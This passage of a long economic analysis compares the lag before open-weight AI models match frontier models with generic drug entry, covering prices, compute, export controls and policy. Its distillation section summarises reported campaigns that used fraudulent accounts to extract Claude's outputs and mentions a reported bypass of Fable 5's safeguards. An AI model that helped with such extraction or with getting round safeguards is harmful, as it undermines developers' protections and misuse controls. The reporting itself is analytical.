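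Other developers may profit from products they sell alongside the model. Nvidia publishes its own open models, called Nemotron, and sells the chips on which most open models run, so wider use of them probably helps its main business. Lambert expects countries that want AI under their own control to turn to open models, because they offer the only affordable way to begin. He also notes that Chinese labs build on one another's published work, so each gains when the others share.

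None of these motives ties the number of open models to the revenue that a given level of capability earns. As Interconnects points out, many people want open models, but the supply depends on which business strategies can pay for them. The premise that larger markets attract more copies therefore fits hosts fairly well, but it is a poor fit for the developers who supply them with models.

### If a few developers stopped

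The waits for an open-weight match depend on very few companies. Six releases from five developers ended all the completed waits in Epoch's table, and two of those releases, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, ended the four most recent waits.

If Moonshot had kept both models closed, the waits for open-weight matches to o3 and o3-pro would have been at most 70 days longer, because Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored high enough to match both and was released 70 days after Kimi K2.5. But GLM-5.1 fell just short of GPT-5, so GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro might still have had no open-weight match when the table ended on 28 May. On those assumptions, the median wait for an open-weight match rises from 220 days to 301. The median wait for a match by any other developer, open or closed, stays at 84 days.

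The true effect could be smaller if another open model would have filled the gap sooner, or larger if other labs would have learned less without Moonshot's models to study. A single company's decision could have moved the forecast by almost three months. The drug data contain nothing comparable, because a large market with ten generic makers still has nine after one leaves.

Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run short of money first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that their models' capabilities will show the effect three to nine months later. It adds that the supply of open models might recover, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running it for millions of users, so another government or company could step in, and because Google, Nvidia and the smaller American firm Arcee AI already publish open models.

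A halt would also leave past releases available, so only the forecast for future levels would change. When generic makers stop production, patients can run out of the drug, but published weights remain on thousands of computers, and any host can offer them again. A forecaster would have some months to adjust the forecast if funding ran short, whereas a developer can decide without warning to keep its next model closed. Alibaba, which publishes many of its models, kept Qwen 3.6 Max closed.

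## How far prices fall after copies appear

FDA figures show that the price of a drug with three generic sellers falls 55% to 68% from the old brand price, while ASPE, the US health department's policy office, estimates a fall of about 20%. The reasons for the difference also matter for AI, where it is just as easy to attribute a price fall to copies when it has other causes.

### Two measurements of generic competition

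Conrad and Lutter (2019), in *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, studied 181 products that got their first generic between 2015 and 2017. A product here is one strength and form of a drug, such as a 20-milligram tablet. For each product, they divided the average generic price in every month after the generic arrived by the brand's average price over the three months before. They sorted the 3,688 monthly ratios by the number of companies selling a generic that month.

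The estimates use both the average price manufacturers receive, which they report to the government insurance programmes, and the price on pharmacies' invoices.

| Generic producers | Monthly observations | Manufacturer's price as share of old brand price (median) | Middle half of observations | Pharmacy invoice price (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,231 | 61% | 45–74% | 70% |
| 2 | 1,015 | 47% | 35–62% | 56% |
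| 3 | 482 | 32% | 26–43% | 45% |
| 4 | 267 | 21% | 15–31% | 27% |
| 6 | 86 | 6% | 4–11% | 10% |
| 10 or more | 207 | 1% | 1–2% | 2% |

Most of the difference between the two prices comes from wholesalers, who add about 19% to the price of a generic and 1% to the price of a brand drug, according to an estimate that Conrad and Lutter cite. The first generic lowers the manufacturer's price by a little over a third, and the price collapses only after several more enter. Most products never had that many generics during the study. Products with one or two generic producers made up 61% of the observations, and the median generic across the whole sample cost 40% of the old brand price.

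ASPE used Medicare prescription records for the 446 drugs in its seller counts to estimate how a generic's price changes with the number of sellers. Its regressions include a separate constant for each drug, which controls for anything about the drug that doesn't change over time. They also control for market size, measured as the number of patients before the first generic entered, projected forward at the growth rate of that class of drug. With a single seller, the generic costs 75% to 85% of the brand's price before generic entry, and with ten or more it costs 20% to 30%.

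The next table shows, for both studies, how far the generic price lies below its level with one seller, in percentage points of the old brand price. The FDA column uses manufacturers' prices, and the ASPE column covers drugs first copied between 2016 and 2019.

| Sellers | FDA | ASPE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 13 |
| 4 | 40 | 18 |
| 6 | 55 | 31 |
| 10 or more | 60 | 54 |

The studies nearly agree on prices with ten sellers and disagree most on prices with four to six. One reason is that Conrad and Lutter's rows for different numbers of sellers contain different drugs. For example, a small drug's generic price might fall from 80% to 75% of the brand's price when a second seller joins, while a large drug's falls from 30% to 25% when a sixth joins. One more seller lowers the price by 5 percentage points in both cases. But comparing the small drug with two sellers to the large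 drug with six gives a difference of 50 points, which wrongly suggests that each of the four additional sellers lowers the price by 12.5 points.

Large markets attract more sellers, and ASPE found that they also have lower prices at any given number of sellers, although for drugs first copied before 2012 the estimated difference is too noisy to distinguish from zero. Conrad and Lutter restricted their sample to newly copied drugs partly to limit this confounding by market size, but a three-year window can't remove it.

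ASPE also measured prices further down the supply chain than either of the FDA's measures, using what Medicare's insurers pay pharmacies for the drug itself. Suppose a brand pill leaves the factory at $5 and its generic at 5 cents, or 1% of the brand price. If the pharmacy and other middlemen add 30 cents to each, the generic costs the insurer about 7% of what the brand does. ASPE's seller counts also include repackagers, which makes each additional seller appear to lower prices less.

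For a drug known to have six generic makers, the FDA's 6% is a reasonable guess at the manufacturer's price. ASPE's estimates are better for predicting how one more seller would change the price. Drugs usually gain sellers over time, and neither study separates the effect of additional sellers from the effect of time.

### Prices and sales in later years

Serra-Burriel, Martin-Bassols and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Prices After Patent Expirations in High-Income Countries*, followed 505 drugs in eight countries from 2011 to 2020. They compared drugs that lost their patents with drugs still protected and measured how much their prices diverged. The price is an average over every version sold, brand or generic, so it falls when generics get cheaper and when patients switch to them.

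| Years after patent expiry | United States | Australia | Germany | United Kingdom | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −32% | −11% | −4% | no fall | −1% |
| 3 | −53% | −36% | −19% | −6% | −5% |
| 5 | −67% | −48% | −27% | −15% | −11% |
| 8 | −82% | −64% | −48% | −32% | −18% |

These falls are relative to the prices of drugs still under patent. The average price of patented drugs in the United States rose by 119% over the period, so some of the 82% may reflect that rise rather than a drop in the prices of expired drugs. The figures are list prices and leave out confidential rebates.

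The molecules are largely the same in every country, so differences in how far prices fall must come mainly from national rules and buying habits. In Italy, a generic must cost at least 20% less than the brand to qualify for reimbursement, and patients who choose a more expensive version pay the difference. *Dynamics of price competition in Italian pharmaceutical off-patent market* (Perna, Cangini and colleagues, 2022) covers 42 drugs there. In the year the first generic appeared, generics cost 48% of the earlier brand price, and the brands had cut their own prices by 32%. Over the next four years, generics fell only to 42%. American prices keep falling for much longer, so a forecaster who applies the American curve to another market is assuming that it has similar institutions.

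Generic prices can rise again when sellers leave. Wouters, Kanavos and McKee (2017), in *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States*, describe the antibiotic doxycycline, whose US price rose from $20 to $1,928 for 500 capsules in six months. They also cite a government count in which 315 of 1,441 generics at least doubled in price at some point between 2010 and 2015.

After generics arrive, American brand companies mostly lose patients and keep their prices. Perna and colleagues note that brand prices in the United States and France tend to stay the same or rise after the patent ends. *Factors Associated With Generic Drug Uptake in the United States* covers 227 drugs that got their first generic between 2012 and 2017. Generics took an average of 66.1% of insurance claims for these drugs in the first year and 82.7% in the second. Among drugs first copied in 2017–2019, the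 brand kept 23% of units a year after the first generic, or 18% if it had been a large seller.

Copies do not have this effect everywhere. *A Five-Year Analysis of Market Share and Sales Growth for Original Drugs* tracked 48 brand drugs in South Korea. The brands still held 89.4% of the market by value a year after the first generic, and 70.6% after five years. More patients were using these drugs by then, so the brands' sales in the fifth year were almost as high as before the generics arrived.

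### Three different AI prices

Three measures of AI prices have moved in different directions. The list price is what a developer charges for a million tokens. The price at fixed capability is the lowest price of any model that is at least as good as a chosen standard. The cost of using the best model available depends on both its list price and how much text it produces to reach an answer.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracks prices from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells models from nearly every major developer. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a model was on sale. Models already on the market became 14% cheaper per year on average, but 11% more expensive per year when weighted by use. Two heavily used models account for most of that rise. Google more than tripled the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in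 July 2025, and the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly quadrupled in August 2026, both after low introductory offers.

The same paper estimates the price at fixed capability with a hedonic index, a method that statisticians also apply to computers and houses. For each week, a regression estimates what a model would cost if its capability, speed and a few other traits were held constant. That price fell by 71% a year, halving in less than seven months. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more for the money, because the prices of old models did not change.

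*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer, because it writes out long chains of working before it replies. The paper multiplies the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them between April 2024 and November 2025. It includes only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

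The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, is 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, which are also consistent with no fall. The speed of the fall depended heavily on the level of performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year (97%) in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold (about 40%) in the lowest.

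Epoch AI's 2025 study of the same question found much faster price falls, of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. Epoch measured the price per token, so its figures don't account for answers getting longer. Its data start in 2023 or earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and it had far fewer models for each benchmark. Both studies found the fastest falls at the highest levels of performance. Without the restriction to the best-value models, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for GPQA drops to 3.8-fold, close to the 3.4-fold that a 71% fall implies.

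Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Nothing comparable happens with a brand drug, because its molecule stays the same.

### Open and closed models compared task by task

AISI used developers' advertised prices to calculate the cost of its hacking tests, comparing pairs of models on tasks that both solved on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, or 60% less. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, or 98% less. In the FDA's figures, discounts of 60% occur with two or three generic producers and discounts of 98% with about nine, but a single developer chose each of these AI discounts.

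The second comparison reflects an unusually low DeepSeek price. AISI published its figures in July 2026. According to the price records in the depreciation paper, DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by about 75% at the start of June and raised it about 3.6-fold at the end of August. If the cost per task rose in proportion, the $0.28 task cost about $1 by September, still less than a tenth of the cost with Opus 4.5.

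A task that both models always solve is likely to be one of the easier ones. On the simulated corporate network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model was worse at attacking the network than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether copies cause the fall

AI prices would fall somewhat even without followers. Chips get cheaper, better software gets more work out of each chip, and developers learn to reach the same score with smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes from competition by looking only at open-weight models. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so hosts should not be able to charge much more than their costs, and a fall in their prices should mostly reflect better technology. If prices across all models fall faster, the difference presumably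 comes from shrinking profit margins on closed models.

The table breaks down the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score. The last row is the rate for all models divided by the rate for open models.

| | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| of which cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
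| of which better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Left for competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

Because these factors multiply, their shares must be calculated on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, competition accounts for about 9% of the fall on science questions and 37% on mathematics. The uncertainty is large, and the plausible ranges for the mathematics trend overlap, at 5-fold to 26-fold for all models and 2-fold to 11-fold for open ones.

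Gundlach and colleagues grouped the GPQA results by score and found that the prices of closed models fell only slightly faster than those of open ones. The difference was clearest for scores between 40% and 60%, where the prices of closed models dropped suddenly and those of open models did not. They suspect that closed models in this range faced competition, although their trend line fits that group badly.

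This method could understate the effect of copying. Its "better algorithms" include distillation, a form of copying in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one. More basically, cheaper chips lower a seller's costs, but a seller without rivals need not pass the savings on to its customers. When Gundlach and colleagues plotted the cheapest way to reach each score as of November 2025, open models made up much of the low-cost and middle part of the curve, and closed models made up the top. Without open models, the lowest price for a middling score would have been higher, even if it had fallen just as fast.

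DeepSeek's V3 and R1 provide a more direct test of whether copies force incumbents to cut their prices. In January 2025 they sold for roughly a tenth of the price of established models, but incumbents made few cuts. In the eight weeks from 20 January, prices on OpenRouter changed at a rate of 1.1 times per model per year, compared with 3.7 at other times. There were 17 cuts among 246 paid models, and five of those were DeepSeek's own. The models priced furthest above V3 became only 9% cheaper on average. American brand-name drug companies respond similarly when generics arrive.

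Copies lower the price when several companies sell the same open-weight model. The depreciation paper examined 43 models sold by their original developer and at least two outside hosts. The developer charged more than the cheapest host 86% of the time. Its price was typically about 3.7 times as high, which puts the cheapest host at about 27% of the developer's price, a level that generic drugs reach with three or four producers. The gap varied widely by developer. Alibaba's prices implied a margin of 83% over the cheapest host, while DeepSeek's implied only 10%, so hosts have little room to undercut a developer that starts with low prices. Some of these discounts may also reflect worse service.

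### What incumbents lose

A brand drug's sales hold up until the first generic arrives, but a frontier model's share of revenue starts to shrink almost immediately. Starting a month after launch, the median frontier model on OpenRouter lost half of its share within 12 weeks and three-quarters within 20. After a year, it had about 4% of that share left.

Open-weight copies can't be the main reason frontier models lose share on OpenRouter, because most of the loss comes before the copies arrive. An open-weight match typically arrives 220 days, or about 31 weeks, after a model's release, and by then the median frontier model has already lost more than three-quarters of its share. The paper attributes 84% of the first-year loss to newer models from other developers, open or closed, and 14% to the developer's own newer models. The 14% rises to about a third under a different assumption about how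 readily customers move between one developer's models. Price changes explain almost none of the loss, unlike with generic drugs, where patients switch to the same drug at a lower price.

The paper also estimates the pressure from open models alone. In its model of the market, the yearly rate at which a developer loses share to them is

θ × s₀ × g

where θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability (2.74), s₀ is the share of buyers who choose something other than a proprietary model (19%) and g is the yearly growth of the frontier (1.03 standard deviations). This gives 0.53 on a logarithmic scale, so a developer would lose about 41% of its share in a year even if every proprietary developer stopped improving. At the 39% share that the paper associates with a narrower gap between open models and the frontier, the yearly loss would be about 66%. For comparison, a developer that stopped releasing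 models while all its rivals carried on would lose about 87%.

These estimates have two weaknesses. The 19% does not measure the use of open models. It consists of free versions of models, models without benchmark results and many small ones, while paid open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are counted among the rivals. The calculation also assumes that open models would keep advancing at the frontier's pace after the frontier developers had stopped, which is doubtful if followers learn from leaders.

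A product can lose market share without losing much income if its market is growing. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than at the start. The Korean brand drugs also lost share in a growing market while their sales held steady. But OpenRouter has been growing faster than the industry. If spending there had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the same model's income would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

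OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can change models by editing one line of code. They do not include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, the speed of switching varies by task. A frontier model's share of programming traffic halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play traffic in about seven months, while its share of translation traffic does not fall in the first year.

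## What delays copiers in each market

The last premise of the drug comparison is that barriers to copying work the same way in both markets. Copying a drug is relatively easy. The patent discloses the formula, and Reiffen and Ward estimate that an application cost a generic maker roughly $1 million in the early 1990s. Generic makers wait because the law forbids them to sell before a certain date.

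Frontier models are protected in almost the opposite way from drugs. The developer keeps the recipe secret, and building an equal model can cost billions of dollars, but in most places no law forbids it. *Old Moats for New Models*, by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, explains why patents do little to protect models. Much AI research may count as an abstract concept, which can't be patented, and patent offices probably work too slowly for the field. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in a free paper in 2017.

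A drug patent blocks generic copies completely until it expires, and then several makers can launch on the same day. The barriers to copying an AI model are mostly costs, which fall gradually as chips get cheaper and knowledge spreads. The hazard rate for a model therefore doesn't jump on a date known in advance, and a forecaster has to estimate how fast each barrier is falling.

### Computing power

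Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training each model. The table gives the estimates in units of 10²⁴ operations, with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
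| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | April 2026 | 9.7 | None |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |

Open models need far less compute. Kimi K2.5 outscored Grok 4 with perhaps a ninetieth of the compute, 202 days later. DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute, 93 days later. The second comparison is firmer because Epoch has more confidence in both compute estimates.

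If followers relied only on general progress in training methods, the delay would be easy to calculate. Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls by a factor f each year, and the follower has 1/r of the leader's compute. The follower then has to wait

ln r / ln f years

With r = 8 and an assumed f of 3, the calculated delay is 1.9 years, over seven times as long as DeepSeek took. At least one other factor must explain the difference. Claude's developer may have used more compute than the score required, the index may overstate R1's capabilities, or DeepSeek may have learned something from the leaders that reduced the compute it needed. Epoch's figures also leave out the experiments before the final training run, some of which a follower can skip if it knows what the leader chose.

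Compute still limits who can try to copy a frontier model. Azoulay and colleagues cite Meta's plan to install 350,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024, which would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices. Meta could use the chips for many models, but even a hundredth of that sum, about $100 million, is about a hundred times what a generic application cost.

### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which should lengthen Chinese developers' lag. It is hard to judge whether it has, because outsiders don't know which chips those developers use. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official is right, the controls didn't keep Moonshot from using banned chips, and stricter enforcement could slow K3's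 successors. If not, Moonshot trained K3 without them, and stricter enforcement would matter less.

American followers provide a rough check on how much chip limits delay copiers, since no export rule restricts their supply. Amazon's Ergo was almost three times as far behind the frontier at its release as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been, so chips were evidently not Amazon's main problem. A company also needs a reason to release a near-frontier model for free, and Moonshot seems to have had a stronger one than Amazon.

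### Secrecy, skill and user data

Leading developers keep secret their models' weights, their training data, their methods for refining a model after its main training, and the details of their computing systems. Azoulay and colleagues cite an index that scored ten leading developers' models on transparency in 2023. The best score was 54% and the median was 37%.

Some of the knowledge a follower lacks was never written down. Choosing settings for a training run, or working out why one is failing, takes judgment that engineers acquire by trial and error. The three economists compare this with the early years of genetic engineering, when the science was public but the technique spread slowly because newcomers had to learn it by working alongside the pioneers. They expect the barrier to weaken as skilled staff become more common and change employers more often.

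Users' data may be a longer-lasting advantage. Developers can train on people's requests and corrections, which show where a model fails, so a popular model improves faster. Open-weight developers get less of this data, because when another company hosts their model, that company receives the requests. But followers can buy some of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers who log users' conversations with American models and sell the logs to other labs.

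### How a lead leaks

Publication is the cheapest route. Any developer can read the transformer paper, and Chinese labs build on one another's reports.

A follower also gains from knowing that something works. Generic makers know from the brand drug's approval that the molecule is effective, and AI developers learn something similar from a rival's release. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1-preview, but the release showed that teaching a model to reason at length before answering improves its results, and DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview 130 days later. Rivals can also learn that something works from an announcement alone. OpenAI presented o3 four months before releasing it, which gave them that much longer to respond.

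Employees who change companies take their skills and often knowledge of which experiments failed. Neither shows up in public data, so the effect on the lag is unknown.

Stealing a model's weights would be the closest equivalent to copying a pill. The thief would have the original model at full quality, without having to train it, and would need only the chips to run it. A forecast based on release dates would miss the theft, because a government or criminal group would have little reason to publish a stolen model. This matters most to security planners, because the lag before a public copy appears is then only an upper limit on how long adversaries must wait.

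### Distillation

Developers routinely use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the accounts broke its terms of service. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. None of the three labs had responded publicly at the time of TechInformed's report. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

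| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
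| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The September counts cover very different periods. DeepSeek's came to about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, and that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If that is right, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service may have tested Claude on some questions. Evaluators who run the downloaded weights avoid this problem.

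The argument became political after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology". American officials named Claude Fable 5 among the models they said Moonshot had distilled. Several AI experts called the charge "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 "went public on July 1" and K3 followed on July 15.

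Xian counted from Fable 5's return to the market. Anthropic had first released it on 9 June and withdrawn it three days later, so outsiders had about 18 days with it before K3 appeared. Nobody could train a model like K3 from scratch in that time, but a developer can add a rival's outputs at the end of training and adjust quickly. In February, Anthropic said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

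Anthropic's evidence only partly supports the officials. According to its September report, Moonshot used Claude heavily, but mostly Opus, the older and weaker line. The report describes only one attempt to copy Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up because Fable's safeguards against hacking requests spoiled the results. Z.ai then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model.

Anthropic doesn't estimate how many months distillation saves. It says that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and that in its own experiments distillation brought large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these labs and has long supported export controls. Outsiders also can't inspect its logs.

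The number of exchanges does not predict which lab catches up first. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot in the February count, yet Moonshot's models ended the four most recent waits in Epoch's May table. Alibaba had more than six times as many as Moonshot from May to July, but Moonshot still had the best open-weight model in December. Distillation may help all these labs, but the differences between them must come from something else, such as skill or which exchanges they collect.

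K3's worst results, on hacking and hard mathematics, fit the distillation account better. Anthropic's safeguards restrict Claude's answers about hacking, so a lab that depended on those answers would learn less about it. But the safeguards don't explain the weak mathematics results, and Moonshot may have put less effort into both areas.

Anthropic's recent measures against distillation provide a better test of how much it speeds up followers. The company strengthened its detection of distillation when it launched Fable 5, and with Fable 5.1 it added safeguards that make the model's reasoning harder to copy. If distillation accounts for much of the followers' speed, open models should take longer to match Fable 5.1 and its successors than they took to match earlier leaders. As of early December 2026, too little time had passed to tell.

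### When the wait begins

A brand drug has one launch date, but an AI capability can be released in stages. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, then put Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, on general sale on 9 June.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, a bypass it considered minor. According to the Free Press Journal, the Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mehta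 (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reports that Anthropic then planned to restrict it to customers who paid by use.

Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index on 4 November. How long this took depends on which event the count starts from.

| Starting event | Days until 4 November |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview goes to selected organisations, April | 188 to 217 |
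| Fable 5 goes on general sale, 9 June | 148 |
| Fable 5 returns, 1 July | 126 |

The April figure assumes that Mythos Preview was no better than Fable 5. If it was better, the wait may not be over. A security planner should count from April, or from whenever Anthropic first had the model internally, because the dangerous ability has existed since then. An investor should count from 9 June, when Anthropic could first sell the model widely, and subtract the weeks when the order kept it off the market.

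Restricting a model also lengthens the lag by closing off distillation. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 by September. But rivals keep working during the restricted period, so if the lag is measured from general release, a later release makes it look shorter. A developer that held every model back for an extra two months could shorten the measured lag by up to two months, even if no follower sped up.

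### Copies from the original company

Brand companies sometimes sell generic versions of their own drugs, either directly or through a partner. These authorized generics are the same product sold under the existing approval without the brand name, so they need no equivalence testing. A company can launch one even during the first challenger's 180 days of exclusivity, which block only other generic makers' approvals. But authorized generics take sales from the brand, so companies have little reason to launch one before an independent generic arrives. An authorized generic therefore usually adds a seller without shortening the wait for the first generic.

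Frontier developers' open-weight releases are different products from their flagship models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, and the open model scored 9.2 points lower on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1 had passed gpt-oss-120b's level 231 days earlier, and DeepSeek's open R1 had passed it in May, so the release did not end a wait for an open model that capable.

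The equivalent of a true authorized generic would be the release of GPT-5's own weights. That would end the wait at once, whatever rivals were doing, and nobody could have predicted it from past lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, so developers do change their minds, though which weights they publish matters more than whether they publish any.

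### The American debate over open weights

Kimi K3 revived a debate in Washington about Chinese models. Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (2026) connects officials' concern with the growing use of these models abroad. Axios published the most detailed reporting, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises at length in *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026).

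In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have required American firms to get a licence to use their technology. The White House considered an order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for incidents. Commerce also circulated a draft rule under its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared over-regulation blocked all three measures, but some of those officials have since left. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) adds that the administration was by then considering procurement rules and security warnings, which could discourage businesses from using Chinese models without formally banning them.

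David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, warned that the leading closed labs already had a duopoly in revenue and wanted the government to remove their open competitors. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

A ban on Chinese models would delay when a law-abiding American business could use a matching model, but not when such a model exists. In early December the best American open model was almost twice as far behind the frontier as the best Chinese one, so a ban in force then would have nearly doubled the lag for such a business. It would have had little effect on attackers. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that a ban may be almost impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. The lag might grow later if Chinese developers lost so much American income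 that they cut back on training.

Limits on what American developers may publish would affect the lag even less, because the open models nearest the frontier are Chinese. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers release weights in tiers, and release the most capable models openly only if the developers have credible evidence that they can control the risks. They stress that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. Their scheme could delay the spread of dangerous skills, but only if the Chinese developers joined it.

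Rules on chips and on access to American models could change when followers catch up, but both would work slowly. Chip controls affect models that a lab has not yet trained, and after a crackdown on fraudulent accounts, followers would still have the exchanges with those models that they had already collected.

### Whether the market will stay concentrated

Azoulay and colleagues expect a few companies to dominate AI, even though they do not expect secrecy or patents to keep new developers out for long. Those companies control six other assets that developers need, which are computing systems, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, influence over benchmarks, private training data and the data that users generate. Success with one makes the others easier to get. Newcomers would end up building applications on the leaders' models, much as app makers depend on the owners of smartphone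 platforms.

Their drug example is insulin. Patents on synthetic insulin formulations expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution. On this view, a forecaster could correctly predict when the first copy would appear and still be wrong about how much competition would follow.

They saw one way out, in which a "rogue" technology giant, possibly Meta, would open its models to weaken the others. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did end three waits in 2024. Since then, open models have come mostly from Chinese companies that have none of the American incumbents' advantages in chips or distribution, a possibility the argument left out.

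Usage data also count against it. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that seven of those eight came from China. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, whose models had received the most text requests there for 51 weeks in a row. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch, though, and cheap models have a larger share of tokens than of revenue. The same survey found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who gave up on open models mostly blamed the work of running them, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of tools. Closed models therefore have the kind of advantage that Azoulay and colleagues had in mind, which can outlast a lead in capability. Sacks' complaint about a duopoly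 concerns revenue, so it can hold even though open models have a large share of OpenRouter traffic.

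## Other comparison groups: rival medicines, biosimilars and copied industrial products

A generic maker waits for a legal date and then sells a cheap, exact copy of a product that no longer changes. By contrast, AI developers behind the leader often build similar models at the same time, without knowing the leader's methods. Catching up is expensive, their models are never identical to the original, and the leader keeps releasing better ones. Some other comparison groups share more of these features.

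### Rival medicines

A follow-on drug is a new molecule that treats a disease in the same way as an earlier drug. Zantac, a follow-on to the ulcer drug Tagamet, received American approval 5.8 years after it. Because the molecule is different, the maker of a follow-on drug has to run full clinical trials but does not have to wait for the first drug's patent to expire.

DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, identified 72 drug classes whose first member won US approval between 1960 and 1998, and 235 follow-on drugs approved by the end of 2003. The table gives the median wait from the first drug in a class to the second, calculated from their list of approval dates. It also shows how many follow-on drugs were already in human trials, or in the large final trials known as Phase III, when the first drug in their class won approval.

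| First drug approved | Median wait for the second drug | Follow-on drugs already in human trials | Already in Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 7.2 years | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 10.2 years | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–1984 | 7.2 years | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–1989 | 4.1 years | 67% | 39% |
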